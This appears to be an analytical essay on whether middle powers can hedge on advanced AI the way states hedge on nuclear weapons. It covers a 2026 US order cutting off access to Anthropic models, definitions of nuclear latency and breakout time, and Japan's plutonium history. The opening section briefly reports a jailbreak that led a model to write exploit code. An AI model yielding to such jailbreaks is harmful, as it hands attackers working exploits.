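# Nuclear latency as a model for states hedging on advanced AI

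## Why states without frontier AI are looking at nuclear history

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude AI models, to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners in the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own non-citizen staff. Anthropic had released both models, which share one underlying system, three days earlier. Fable 5 went to the general public with heavy guardrails against misuse, while Mythos 5, with fewer guardrails, went to a small group of vetted organisations that use it to find and repair weaknesses in software. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality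 immediately, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, but kept its older models available.

The department cited national security and, by Anthropic's account, gave no details. Details emerged over the following days. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets around a model's guardrails. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that it turned to export controls only after the company refused. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and the flaws minor. It later tested other models on the same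 task. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all of them could produce the same exploit code, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but if it is right, the reported jailbreak gave foreigners nothing they could not already get elsewhere.

The department did not publish its legal basis either. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks it most likely relied on the Export Administration Regulations, under which releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The regulations allow the department to impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately by letter. The department had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but had never enforced export controls on access to an AI model.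 It is doubtful that the regulations cover such access, since a person who uses a model over the internet never receives a copy of it, and US export law has not traditionally covered foreign use of online software. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to change that. The letter still took effect in one evening, and the department did not have to make any finding about the countries it was cutting off.

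Britain spent the weekend asking Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban, but a source close to him told *The Telegraph* that there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. In France, Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced that the civil service would adopt a tool built on the models of Mistral, a Paris start-up. "We cannot rely on the goodwill of certain partners," he said, according to Bergen and Nussbaum's *Trump's Anthropic crackdown sets off AI alarms for US allies*, which also reports angrier remarks from members of parliament and party leaders. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, was milder. "Nobody's done anything wrong in this situation," he told reporters, but he said it would be a mistake to accept it and fail to diversify, according to Bloomberg Law's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban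 Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026). Earlier that year, he had called for a coalition of "middle powers", here meaning advanced or large economies other than the United States and China.

The G7 leaders met at Évian that same week, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, used the meeting to look for a way around the ban. Bloomberg Law's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) reports that he led talks with the other leaders and the heads of the AI companies. They discussed letting selected "trusted partners" use the most advanced American models, according to diplomats cited in Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). The European Union had particular reason to want this, because Anthropic had offered it access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and Chatham House's *The US government's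 latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that it lost the offer within days.

Access returned in stages, starting with US organisations. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). On 30 June it lifted the controls altogether, and on 1 July Fable 5 returned to users worldwide, 19 days after the order. Foreign organisations in the Mythos programme had to wait while Anthropic and the government worked out who else could use Mythos 5. The Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again (Axios, *Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026).

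Government control over new models then became more routine. OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 models in late June at the government's request and released them broadly only after the administration agreed in July. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that by mid-July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. In August the administration reportedly settled a review framework for the most capable models and declined to publish it. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that this "voluntary" framework is in effect a licensing regime, because every developer had seen what happened to Anthropic. Two months later the framework was still secret, and Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About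 the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* that one open question was whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

*Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026) argues that the order of 12 June should worry allies less than the headlines suggested. Reiners sees it as a hasty response to the jailbreak by officials who had only one tool available, and points out that a White House trying to coerce its allies has less self-destructive ways to do it than shutting down its own most profitable companies. The damage was also small, because Fable 5 had been on the market for only three days, so hardly anyone abroad can have come to depend on it, and the previous Claude models kept running. But Reiners also reports that Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, went to Washington to sign a supply-chain pact, asked above all for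 a guarantee of future access to American chips and models, and came home without one. Even if Reiners is right about the motive, allies are still exposed, because an order that wasn't aimed at them cut them off.

The episode made two questions more pressing for the middle powers: whether a state that does not build frontier models (those among the most capable in existence at a given date) can keep the capacity to build one, and whether the dominant state, which leads in the technology and can restrict others' access to it, would let it do so. Some analysts reject the premise. Anton Leicht, in *The Moonshot*, had doubted national frontier programmes, but now argues that if the frontier is as important as it looks and America as volatile, a country that wants sovereignty has to compete there, because a hedge will not provide it. Tom Reed, who interviewed him, gives his estimate of the price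 as about $500 billion over four years, shared among a group of allied democracies. Some economists instead want Europe to adopt the best foreign models quickly and accept the risk. A month before the order, *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy* (Ward-Jackson and McBride, 2026) had proposed a middle course called "AI latency", the standing capacity to build or scale up a capable model quickly without running a frontier programme now. It listed sudden export restrictions among the events that might lead a state to use that capacity.

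The idea of latency comes from nuclear strategy, where it means having the technical means to make nuclear weapons without having made them, whatever the intention. Ward-Jackson and McBride, like most people who use the comparison, treat Japan as the clearest case. It built a large civilian nuclear industry and acquired a stock of separated plutonium and the related engineering expertise, but has never made a bomb. South Korea has debated acquiring a similar capacity. The attraction for a government in Paris or Ottawa is that Japan has an option other states must take into account, while paying for a nuclear power industry instead of an arsenal.

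### Fissile material, the treaty and the inspectors

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, and for most states producing it is the hardest part. Physicists settled the principles of a simple bomb in the 1940s. The amount of material needed is small. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the inspectorate that reports to the United Nations, estimates that a state could make one bomb from roughly 8 kilograms of plutonium, or from highly enriched uranium containing roughly 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235.

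Two industrial processes, enrichment and reprocessing, yield such material, and both have civilian uses. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, nowadays by spinning uranium gas in long cascades of centrifuges. Most power reactors burn fuel at 3 to 5 per cent, and weapons designers want about 90 per cent. Most of the separation work comes early, when the plant removes the bulk of the unwanted uranium-238, so uranium fit for a power station has already had roughly two thirds of the work needed to bring it to weapons grade. Plutonium forms inside any uranium-fuelled reactor as it runs. A reprocessing plant dissolves the spent fuel and chemically separates the plutonium, which can then go into new reactor fuel or a weapon.

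The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is the legal setting for nuclear latency. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had tested a device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and in return keeps a right to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. The treaty does not ban enrichment or reprocessing, so a member may build plants that would bring it close to a bomb, provided that it declares them, uses them peacefully and lets inspectors in. A member may also leave on three months' notice if it judges that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

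The inspections are called safeguards. IAEA staff audit a state's records of its nuclear material, measure and sample the material, and install seals and cameras in the plants to detect any diversion to weapons early enough for other governments to react. The agency cannot stop a diversion, but it can raise the alarm and refer the matter to the UN Security Council.

### Training, chips and open weights

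An advanced AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for a given input. Developers train a model by running enormous quantities of text and other data through it and gradually adjusting the weights to improve its outputs. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Running the finished model takes far less computation per request, though a company with hundreds of millions of users also needs a great many chips to serve them. A state with a modest data centre can therefore run models that it could not have trained.

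AI chips are the scarce input. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, factories in Taiwan make the most advanced ones, and those factories depend on machines from the Dutch firm ASML. The United States and China together control more than 90 per cent of the world's AI data-centre capacity, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*. The United States has restricted chip exports for years, and in November 2026 the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS, also issued a rule on remote use to stop restricted customers, chiefly Chinese companies, from renting computing time in third countries (BIS 2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) also lists Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand as countries to which exporters now need a licence under the rule to send advanced chips, with an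 exception for buyers that have American parent companies.

Whether a foreign government can lose access to a model depends on who holds the weights. Anthropic keeps its own and sells access over the internet, so it was able to turn off Fable 5 worldwide in an evening. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run the model, and nobody can recall a downloaded copy. According to Just Security, whoever has the weights can also run the model without restrictions, modify it, or study it to develop a competitor. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, including Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi. A state that relies on them is safe from a shutdown order but still depends on a foreign company for the next version.

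Distillation, the training of a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one, lets the smaller model acquire much of the stronger one's skill with a fraction of the computation. The method has a drawback for a state that fears losing access to stronger models, because after a cutoff it could distil only from open-weight models or from outputs it had already collected.

"Frontier" is a relative term, so a model can drop out of the category without changing. In late 2026 three American developers lead: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia also build advanced models, as do Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi. The best Chinese open-weight models run some months behind the American leaders. No middle power has a frontier developer of its own. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its parent company is American, and in June the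 British government could not count on its models any more than on Anthropic's. Mistral is the only large developer in the European Union. Canada has a smaller one, Cohere, which took over the struggling German firm Aleph Alpha in 2026 and reported "huge" new interest in the days after the order.

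## Latency, hedging and the nuclear threshold defined

Ward-Jackson and McBride took the word "latency" from nuclear specialists, who have never settled what it means. The specialists use "latency", "hedging" and "threshold", often interchangeably, for states that could build a bomb but have not. A government that wants to imitate such a state needs to know which kind it has in mind. These states may have built the same plants for different reasons, and even those that want the option of a bomb may be years apart in how soon they could build one.

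Levite and Dalton (2026) try to distinguish latency, hedging and the nuclear threshold in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*. Both work at the Carnegie Endowment, and Levite was previously a senior official of the Israeli Atomic Energy Commission. By "latency" they mean advanced nuclear capabilities that a state accumulates without planning for a weapons option, as a by-product of peaceful or unrelated military programmes. A hedging state develops such capabilities on purpose but chooses not to build a weapon for now. A threshold state already has what it needs to produce its first nuclear device about three to six months after deciding to build one. They regard the threshold as the most advanced form of hedging and think a state can stay there indefinitely, whereas most earlier writers treated it as a stage on the way to a bomb.

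Levite and Dalton put these conditions on one scale, with times that they describe as rough estimates:

| Stage | What the state has | What it intends | Time to a weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latency | General technical capacity | No weapons purpose | More than two years |
| Hedging | An option that it created deliberately and can reverse | To keep the choice open | More than six months |
| Threshold | A programme for fissile material, basic weapons work and possible means of delivery | To be able to build quickly, without building yet | Three to six months |
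| "A screwdriver's turn away" | Finished components that it has not assembled | To have a full weapons capability | Weeks, or as little as hours |

Capability and intention rise together on this scale, but a state can have much of one and little of the other. Levite and Dalton write that Japan could probably build nuclear weapons within months, and that there is little public evidence that it plans to. The short time it would need puts Japan at or near the threshold, but its intentions put it among the latent states. This conflict arises because Levite and Dalton use two tests. Their opening definition of a threshold state concerns only means and time. Later they list features that every threshold state must have, including an intention to reach the threshold, a plan for converting quickly to weapons, and some idea of how to use the position for political gain. A state that acquired the means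 by accident would meet the opening definition but not the later requirements.

Other writers avoid the problem by leaving intention out of latency. Fuhrmann (2024), in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, a chapter of his book on the influence that states without nuclear weapons get from nuclear technology, counts deliberate programmes as latent too. One of his examples is Yugoslavia, which had reactors and a small reprocessing plant by 1966. In 1977 one of its senior commanders, General Ivan Kukoč, warned that an armed attack on the country would make it build nuclear weapons. The warning was deliberate, and on the Carnegie definitions Yugoslavia was trying to hedge. Bowen and Moran (2014), in *Iran's Nuclear Programme*, also treat latency as physical capability, which comes with any advanced nuclear industry whatever the government wants. For them hedging is "nuclear latency with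 intent". Levite and Dalton would not use the word latency for what South Korean politicians mean when they call for "nuclear latency", because those politicians want it expressly to be able to build weapons.

The broad sense of latency is more practical because foreign governments can count a state's plants and estimate its stocks, but they have to guess at its motives, which may change with its leaders. In this sense, latency refers to what a state could do, hedging to why it keeps that capacity, and the threshold to how soon it could use it. A state can be latent, hedging and at the threshold at once.

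Fissile material alone does not put a state at the threshold. Levite and Dalton list five attributes:

- fissile material
- weaponisation, meaning the people, facilities and knowledge to build a working device around the material
- delivery vehicles, such as missiles or aircraft, that can carry the device to a target
- militarisation, meaning armed forces with the training and procedures to deploy, guard and control such weapons
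- a policy and strategy for holding the option in reserve, getting political use out of it and managing the objections at home and abroad

States may acquire these capabilities at different rates. One with a stock of nearly weapons-grade uranium but little weapons engineering might build a crude device within six months and take much longer to produce a missile warhead. Another that has the engineering and missiles ready and lacks only the material could have a deliverable weapon soon after obtaining it. Either could be described as "six months from the bomb". Levite and Dalton compare staying at the threshold to occupying a climber's last camp below a summit, which is costly to maintain and where other people may try to force the climber up or down.

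### Levite's hedging and Narang's three kinds

Levite had introduced the idea of hedging more than twenty years earlier, in *Never Say Never Again* (2003), to explain why dozens of states had not acquired nuclear weapons, as many people in the 1960s expected. He argued that many states had started towards a bomb and then reversed course, held back or settled for hedging, and he gave most of the credit to the United States for creating a political climate that encouraged them to do so. As Bowen and Moran quote him, hedging is a strategy of "maintaining, or at least appearing to maintain, a viable option" to acquire nuclear weapons fairly rapidly, within several weeks to a few years, using the state's own technology.

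That definition is broader than the 2026 one. "Appearing to maintain" means that a bluff can count as hedging. The time range covers both states at the threshold and states that the later scale, judging by its timings, would class as merely latent. Levite wanted a category between pursuing nuclear weapons and giving them up that could include the many countries that had stopped somewhere along the way. His examples included Japan, as well as Britain, Egypt and Sweden at different periods. A state can also move down to hedging from an active weapons programme, which the Washington Institute calls "nuclear reversal". In 2026 Levite and Dalton chose a much narrower range because they were writing for officials who have to decide when another country's programme is close enough to need a response.

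In *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, the MIT political scientist Vipin Narang (2017) sorts states by how they pursue nuclear weapons. He argues that scholars have mostly asked why states want these weapons and have largely ignored how they try to get them, although the method affects both their chances of success and other governments' opportunities to stop them. He distinguishes four strategies: a state can hedge, sprint openly for a bomb, hide its programme, or build a bomb under the protection of a great power that has reasons to ignore the effort.

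Narang also divides hedging into three kinds, which Shaw (2022) describes in *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy*, a review of Narang's book *Seeking the Bomb*. A state that faces no acute security threat will engage in technical hedging: it develops the relevant technology, and its attitude to weapons is "explicitly not now, but implicitly not never". A threatened state with a formal guarantee of protection from a great power will engage in insurance hedging. It shortens the time it would need to build a bomb and lets it be known that it will build one if some condition arises, typically the loss of the guarantee. A threatened state without a guarantor will engage in hard hedging for as long as its politicians cannot agree to build. Once they agree, it stops hedging and pursues the bomb by one of the other strategies. MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear* (2022) gives Argentina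 and Brazil as technical hedgers, Japan and Germany as insurance hedgers, and Sweden and Switzerland as hard hedgers.

This classification is meant to help other governments choose a response. An insurance hedger's protector can repeat its guarantee. According to Shaw, Narang observes that the United States has done so each time Japanese leaders hinted at going nuclear. With a hard hedger, outsiders can try to keep domestic opinion divided. MIT reports that Narang's model, built from these variables, correctly predicts more than 85 per cent of the historical cases. It counts 29 countries that made some effort towards nuclear weapons, 19 that tried to develop them and 10 that succeeded. Shaw objects that Narang chose only states that had seriously considered a bomb, so his theory cannot explain the majority that never did, even those that invested heavily in nuclear technology, which Levite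 and Dalton call latent. Narang's categories fit the proposal for AI latency better than Levite and Dalton's does, because Ward-Jackson and McBride propose that a state keep capacity in reserve for specified events such as sudden export restrictions, as an insurance hedger does.

### Measuring breakout time

Public debate about how close a state is to a bomb usually focuses on its breakout time. Nuclear analysts usually measure this from the decision to build a bomb until the state has one "significant quantity" of fissile material. The IAEA uses this term for its estimate of the material needed for one bomb, 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 of uranium-235, which is a cautious figure for a first-generation weapon. For an enrichment programme, analysts essentially divide the separation work still needed to bring the state's stock up to weapons grade by the rate at which its centrifuges can do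 that work. Breakout time falls if the state installs more centrifuges or starts with partly enriched uranium.

Material is worth counting because, according to Levite and Dalton, it is a critical bottleneck that outsiders can see and measure more easily than weapons research. The historical record supports the view that it is hard to produce. According to figures Fuhrmann collects, countries took about six years on average to show that they could enrich uranium or reprocess plutonium at all, and ten to produce significant quantities. Of the eighteen that tried to develop centrifuges, only seven succeeded. Fuhrmann thinks a state with enough material could make at least a crude bomb with relative ease.

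Breakout time also partly reflects what inspectors can count. The IAEA is the only international body that monitors for nuclear proliferation, and its mandate covers only nuclear material and associated activities. No international body has a formal mandate to assess a state's warhead engineering or missiles. Governments try to learn about these through intelligence, but they have nothing comparable to the IAEA's audited accounts of nuclear material.

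Breakout time covers only the production of the fissile material. The state would still have to make a device from it and, for a usable weapon, a warhead and the means to deliver it. The estimate assumes that the state drops its commitments, goes as fast as it can and meets no interference. A secret effort, which analysts call "sneak-out", would presumably take longer, but other governments might not know that it had started.

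The people who make the estimates have their own biases. Scientists inside a programme know the state of the work, but they have never built a bomb, and some have reasons to overpromise. Iraqi scientists appear to have promised Saddam Hussein a pace that was technically impossible. Foreign experts usually come from nuclear-armed states and judge by their own governments' practice, which may be decades old and place more weight on caution and reliability than a state in a hurry would. Politicians then play the result up or down to suit other aims. Even for Japan, which opens its nuclear facilities to inspectors, the estimates Fuhrmann cites range from under six months to about two years.

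Counting enrichment and reprocessing plants can also understate how quickly a rich industrial country could build a bomb without them. The United States had made little progress on either process when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, but it had a deliverable bomb less than four years later. Fuhrmann suggests that a highly industrialised state with no such programme might manage it today in less than a year, if it made the bomb its top national priority. That is a guess, and it is much shorter than his averages of six and ten years, though probably few of the countries behind those averages worked with that urgency. If he is right, general scientific and industrial strength is a large part of latency, and safeguards do not measure it. Shaw recalls that the political scientist Scott Sagan, after comparing several ways of scoring countries, concluded in 2010 that any general measure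 of nuclear latency "is likely to be a chimera".

An estimate of how many weeks or months a state would need to build a bomb does not show what its government intends to do. Bowen and Moran found that commentators on Iran regularly inferred its aims from technical estimates of how close it was to a bomb. They proposed also looking at how leaders justify the programme at home and how diplomats explain it abroad, and conceded that any reading of intent could still be wrong.

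### What the treaty leaves undefined

The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges members without nuclear weapons "not to manufacture or otherwise acquire" them. Levite and Dalton point out that the treaty defines neither term. The safeguards agreements that members sign do not settle the question, because inspectors check only whether a state has declared its nuclear material, facilities and activities correctly and completely. A state that declares everything may therefore build up stocks of weapons-usable material and the plants to make it. The treaty also does not forbid a few activities that have hardly any civilian use today, notably enriching uranium beyond 20 per cent and casting uranium or plutonium metal.

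The negotiators of the 1960s understood that several governments would give up nuclear weapons only if they kept some way back to them in an emergency. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allowed this, because a state that withdrew could then make military use of the plants and material it had legally built up as a member. Italy wanted still more room, and for several years it delayed ratification while it advanced its fuel-cycle programmes so that it could produce weapons if circumstances required. Levite argued in 2003 that the treaty had encouraged some states to exchange weapons programmes for hedging, and he attributed this to its flexible definitions and to safeguards that concentrate on material.

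The bargain worked fairly well. Nearly every state eventually joined, and many of those that had considered nuclear weapons later moved back even from the threshold. But the negotiators assumed that weapons-grade material would remain hard to make and harder to hide, and Levite and Dalton think that centrifuges have undermined both assumptions. The negotiators also expected only the established nuclear powers to use such material outside inspection for permitted military purposes, such as fuelling submarines, but other states are now interested in doing the same.

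No agreed rule defines when a state moves from having the option to build a nuclear weapon to acquiring one. Levite and Dalton presume that a state within hours or days of assembling a weapon has crossed the threshold, but this is their own judgement. A careful government can get most of the way to a weapon while staying well short of that point. Bowen and Moran cite a 1972 study in which the political scientist George Quester foresaw that some states might accumulate plutonium first and leave bomb design until later, so that they could honestly deny working on a bomb.

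### Israel, India, Belgium and Argentina

Israel never joined the treaty, so the argument in its case is only about capability. By 1968, American intelligence believed that Israel could assemble nuclear weapons very quickly by connecting the "last wires". Leaks to the press in 1970 described enough plutonium for a weapon and components ready for quick assembly. Levite and Dalton present this as an early case of the threshold, but they also write that a state that has produced weapon cores and components has arguably passed it. By that standard, the leaks seem to place Israel at the next stage, a screwdriver's turn away from a weapon. They did not specify which technical elements were in place, so nobody can tell from them which stage Israel had reached.

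Fuhrmann counts Israel as nuclear-armed from 1967, when it is widely thought to have assembled its first bomb, although it has never confirmed or denied having one. If Israel counted as latent after 1967, any caution by its enemies would look like evidence that latency deters attack, when they may have been afraid of an actual bomb. Narang's scheme avoids the dispute because it does not depend on how close Israel was to a bomb at a given date. MIT describes Israel as a case of sheltered pursuit, which it was able to complete in the 1960s partly because of tacit American support.

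The usual definition of a threshold state concerns a first device, so India does not fit it. India exploded a device in 1974, described it as a "peaceful nuclear explosion", and then had no weapons for years. If breakout means producing one bomb's worth of material, India had already completed it. Levite and Dalton nevertheless place India at the threshold before the test and probably for a decade or more after it, until it decided in the late 1980s or early 1990s to begin manufacturing weapons. By their account, India needed only final assembly to have a weapon during the 1990s, and in 1998 it tested weapons and declared itself a nuclear-weapon state. This reading is reasonable, but it depends on attributes that breakout time leaves out. After the 1974 test, India had shown that it could produce the material and detonate it, but it had not yet produced a stock of components or decided to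 have an arsenal.

A nuclear test is a poor guide to whether a state has crossed the nuclear threshold, though it is the most visible sign. India tested a device but did not immediately build weapons. After Soviet and American officials discovered South Africa's test site in the Kalahari desert in 1977 and pressed it to stop, South Africa continued in secret and built a handful of weapons without carrying out a test.

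Belgium and Argentina were roughly equally close to a bomb in the early 1980s, and Fuhrmann judges that Belgium might well have won a race to build one. Other governments worried about Argentina but, as far as he can find, gave no thought to a Belgian bomb. He attributes the difference to Argentina's active programme to produce fissile material, which Belgium lacked. In his view, an active programme makes other states consider how a country might respond if they threatened it. On this account, a state gets little influence from a capacity that nobody notices, however short its breakout time.

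However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the plants. Belgium belonged to NATO and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whereas Argentina had a military government until the end of 1983 and did not join the treaty until 1995. Belgium's own past is better evidence for Fuhrmann. In the late 1950s it announced that it would host a pilot reprocessing plant, and a 1958 CIA assessment predicted "strong pressures in Belgium" to build nuclear weapons if France and West Germany did so. The plant ran from 1966 to 1974, and by the early 1980s that concern had disappeared. But Belgium ratified the treaty in 1975, the year after the plant stopped, so it is hard to tell whether the closure or the ratification reassured its neighbours.

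## Japan's plutonium and the option it leaves open

Japan built a pilot reprocessing plant in the 1970s and started work on a far larger one in 1993. It is still trying to open the larger plant, although the reactors that most needed the plutonium have failed. Belgium, by contrast, closed its reprocessing plant after eight years. *Japan's Plutonium Program* (Kitamura 1996) identified Japan as the only state without nuclear weapons then running both enrichment and reprocessing plants. *Japan's Nuclear Hedge* (Samuels and Schoff 2013) still described it as the only such state with the full range of fuel-cycle technology.

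Japan's official reason for its plutonium program has always been energy. The country has almost no fuel of its own, and in the late 1970s it got 75 per cent of its energy resources from Middle Eastern oil states, according to the US State Department's *US Japanese Negotiations on the Tokai Mura Reprocessing Facility*. Its planners put their hopes in fast breeder reactors, which turn uranium-238 into plutonium and can make more fuel than they burn. Running breeders requires reprocessing spent fuel, so Japan set out to master every stage of the fuel cycle.

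The question of whether Japan should have nuclear weapons arose almost as soon as its nuclear programme began. The Atomic Energy Basic Law of 1955 limited nuclear work to peaceful purposes. Two years later Prime Minister Nobusuke Kishi, who thought Japan needed nuclear weapons to have influence in the world, had his legal advisers declare that the constitution allowed them for self-defence. According to Samuels and Schoff, an original member of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission recalled repeated pressure to do basic research on making a bomb.

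### The secret studies and the three principles

China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964. The following year Prime Minister Eisaku Sato asked the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, to promise that the United States would use nuclear weapons against China in a war, and President Johnson's government agreed. Sato's government also secretly commissioned studies of a Japanese bomb. A 1968 technical report found that Japan could build a small number of bombs without great difficulty or expense. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Japan and America's Nuclear Posture* attributes the work of 1968 to 1970 to a panel of four university academics. Their 1970 political analysis advised against a bomb. Takuya Kubo, a senior defence official, made a similar case in 1971. He argued that Japan was so small and crowded that it would lose more than it gained in any nuclear exchange, so its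 enemies would doubt that it would ever fire.

In December 1967 Sato announced the three non-nuclear principles, under which Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, make them or let anyone bring them in. A year later he made them one of the "four pillars" of his nuclear policy, along with disarmament, civilian nuclear power and reliance on American nuclear protection. Japan signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970. Sato won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1974, though in private he had called the principles "nonsense". Some historians think he had talked of a Japanese bomb only to get firmer promises from the United States.

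The clearest written statement of a hedge is in a 1969 policy study, in which Foreign Ministry officials wrote that Japan would "keep the economic and technical potential for the production of nuclear weapons" whether or not it joined the treaty. This is compatible with the academics' advice, since a government can decide against a bomb and still want to be able to build one. Historians disagree about how far the study reflects the views of Sato's government as a whole.

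### Tokai and the American consent

Japan's power reactors ran largely on American uranium, and the agreement under which Japan bought it gave Washington a say in whether Japan could reprocess the spent fuel. For years this hardly mattered, because the United States encouraged reprocessing. Then India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and Jimmy Carter warned about the dangers of plutonium in his presidential campaign. In 1977 he indefinitely deferred commercial reprocessing at home and asked other countries to pause. His officials did not think inspections solved the problem, because a state could later renounce them and keep its plutonium.

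In 1977 Japan was about to start its pilot reprocessing plant at Tokai-mura, north-east of Tokyo. Mike Mansfield, the new American ambassador, reported that this was the most critical issue between the two countries, according to Smith, Holbrooke and Nye (1977), *Options Paper to the President on the Japanese Nuclear Reprocessing Facility*. Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda called Japan's nuclear energy goals a matter of life and death. President Carter wanted to stop the plant from opening, but Mansfield talked him out of it by warning of lasting harm to relations, according to declassified documents described in The Japan Times' *U.S. withdrew opposition to Tokai plant* (2003). That September the two governments agreed that Japan could reprocess 99 tonnes of American-origin fuel at Tokai, and they later extended the arrangement to April 1981. If that fuel held as much plutonium per tonne as Japan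 now expects from its newer plant, it would yield about 0.8 tonnes of plutonium, enough for roughly a hundred bombs.

A 1978 US law barred Japan from reprocessing US-supplied fuel without American approval, and the Japanese resented having to ask each time. Gerard Smith, Carter's non-proliferation envoy, wanted to give general consent in advance because he feared that allies had come to see the United States as an unreliable supplier. Gerald Oplinger of the National Security Council staff replied that the reprocessing plants then planned would produce a surplus of several hundred tonnes of plutonium by 2000, which would be "a danger in itself". The National Security Archive's *Japan Announces Policy Change on Plutonium Overhang* (2018), which publishes these papers, also describes a report that a White House commentary called "something of a bombshell". In it, Japan's own Atomic Energy Research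 Institute concluded that the country did not need a second reprocessing plant.

Carter lost the 1980 election before Smith's idea could become policy, but the Reagan administration took it up. Its 1987 agreement with Japan, which Congress approved in 1988, gave Japan "comprehensive advanced consent" to reprocess American-origin fuel. The agreement continued automatically when its thirty-year term ended in 2018, and either government can now end it on six months' notice.

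### Rokkasho and the present stock

With the consent secured, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, a company set up by the electricity utilities, began building a commercial-scale plant in 1993 at Rokkasho, in the northern prefecture of Aomori. It planned to finish in 1997 but has since postponed completion 27 times, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026). Equipment trouble caused most of the early delays. Test runs began in 2006 but stopped for about three and a half years because of problems with the furnace that seals radioactive waste in glass. Japan tightened its safety rules after the Fukushima accident of 2011, and the regulator has been reviewing the plant against them ever since. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant delayed until at least 2027* (2024) attributes much of the latest delay to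 the company's model of how the ground would move in an earthquake.

The current deadline for completing Rokkasho is March 2027, but Aomori's governor has said that the company will miss it. In June 2026 the company finished explaining its design to the regulator but needed another three to four months to prepare an amended application, according to a progress report by METI (2026), the economy ministry. Even if the plant is completed on time, it will produce no plutonium at first. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026) reports that the company plans to produce 0.6 tonnes in the six months to March 2028 and 3.2 tonnes a year by the financial year 2030.

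It is unclear what Japan would do with that much plutonium. Its prototype breeder, Monju, ran for 250 days in more than twenty years, and the government decided in 2016 to scrap it. The fallback is to mix plutonium with uranium into MOX (mixed oxide) fuel for ordinary reactors. Four reactors can take it, and the Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) expected them to use only about 0.7 tonnes in the current financial year. The commission's paper on changes to the medium-term reprocessing plan gives their combined normal use as 2.1 tonnes a year. At its planned rate, Rokkasho would therefore add about a tonne a year to the stock unless more reactors take the fuel.

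At the end of 2025 Japan owned about 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium, according to the Cabinet Office's *Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026). Most of it was abroad, because Japanese utilities had long paid plants in Britain and France to reprocess their fuel.

| Where the plutonium was at the end of 2025 | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| Britain | 21.7 |
| France | 12.8 |
| Japan | 9.9 |
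| Total | 44.4 |

The plutonium held in Japan came to 9,911 kilograms, enough for about 1,240 bombs at the IAEA's figure of 8 kilograms each. Germany, which also once had a large nuclear industry, reported a stock that rounds to zero at the end of 2024.

### Why 1,240 bombs' worth is not 1,240 bombs

The figure is a poor guide to what Japan could do quickly. The domestic stock rose by about 1.3 tonnes in 2025, or 160 bombs' worth, because a ship brought finished MOX fuel from France for the Takahama power station. Japan separated no plutonium that year. Most of the plutonium in Japan is in MOX powder or fuel, and weapon builders would have to separate it from the uranium again.

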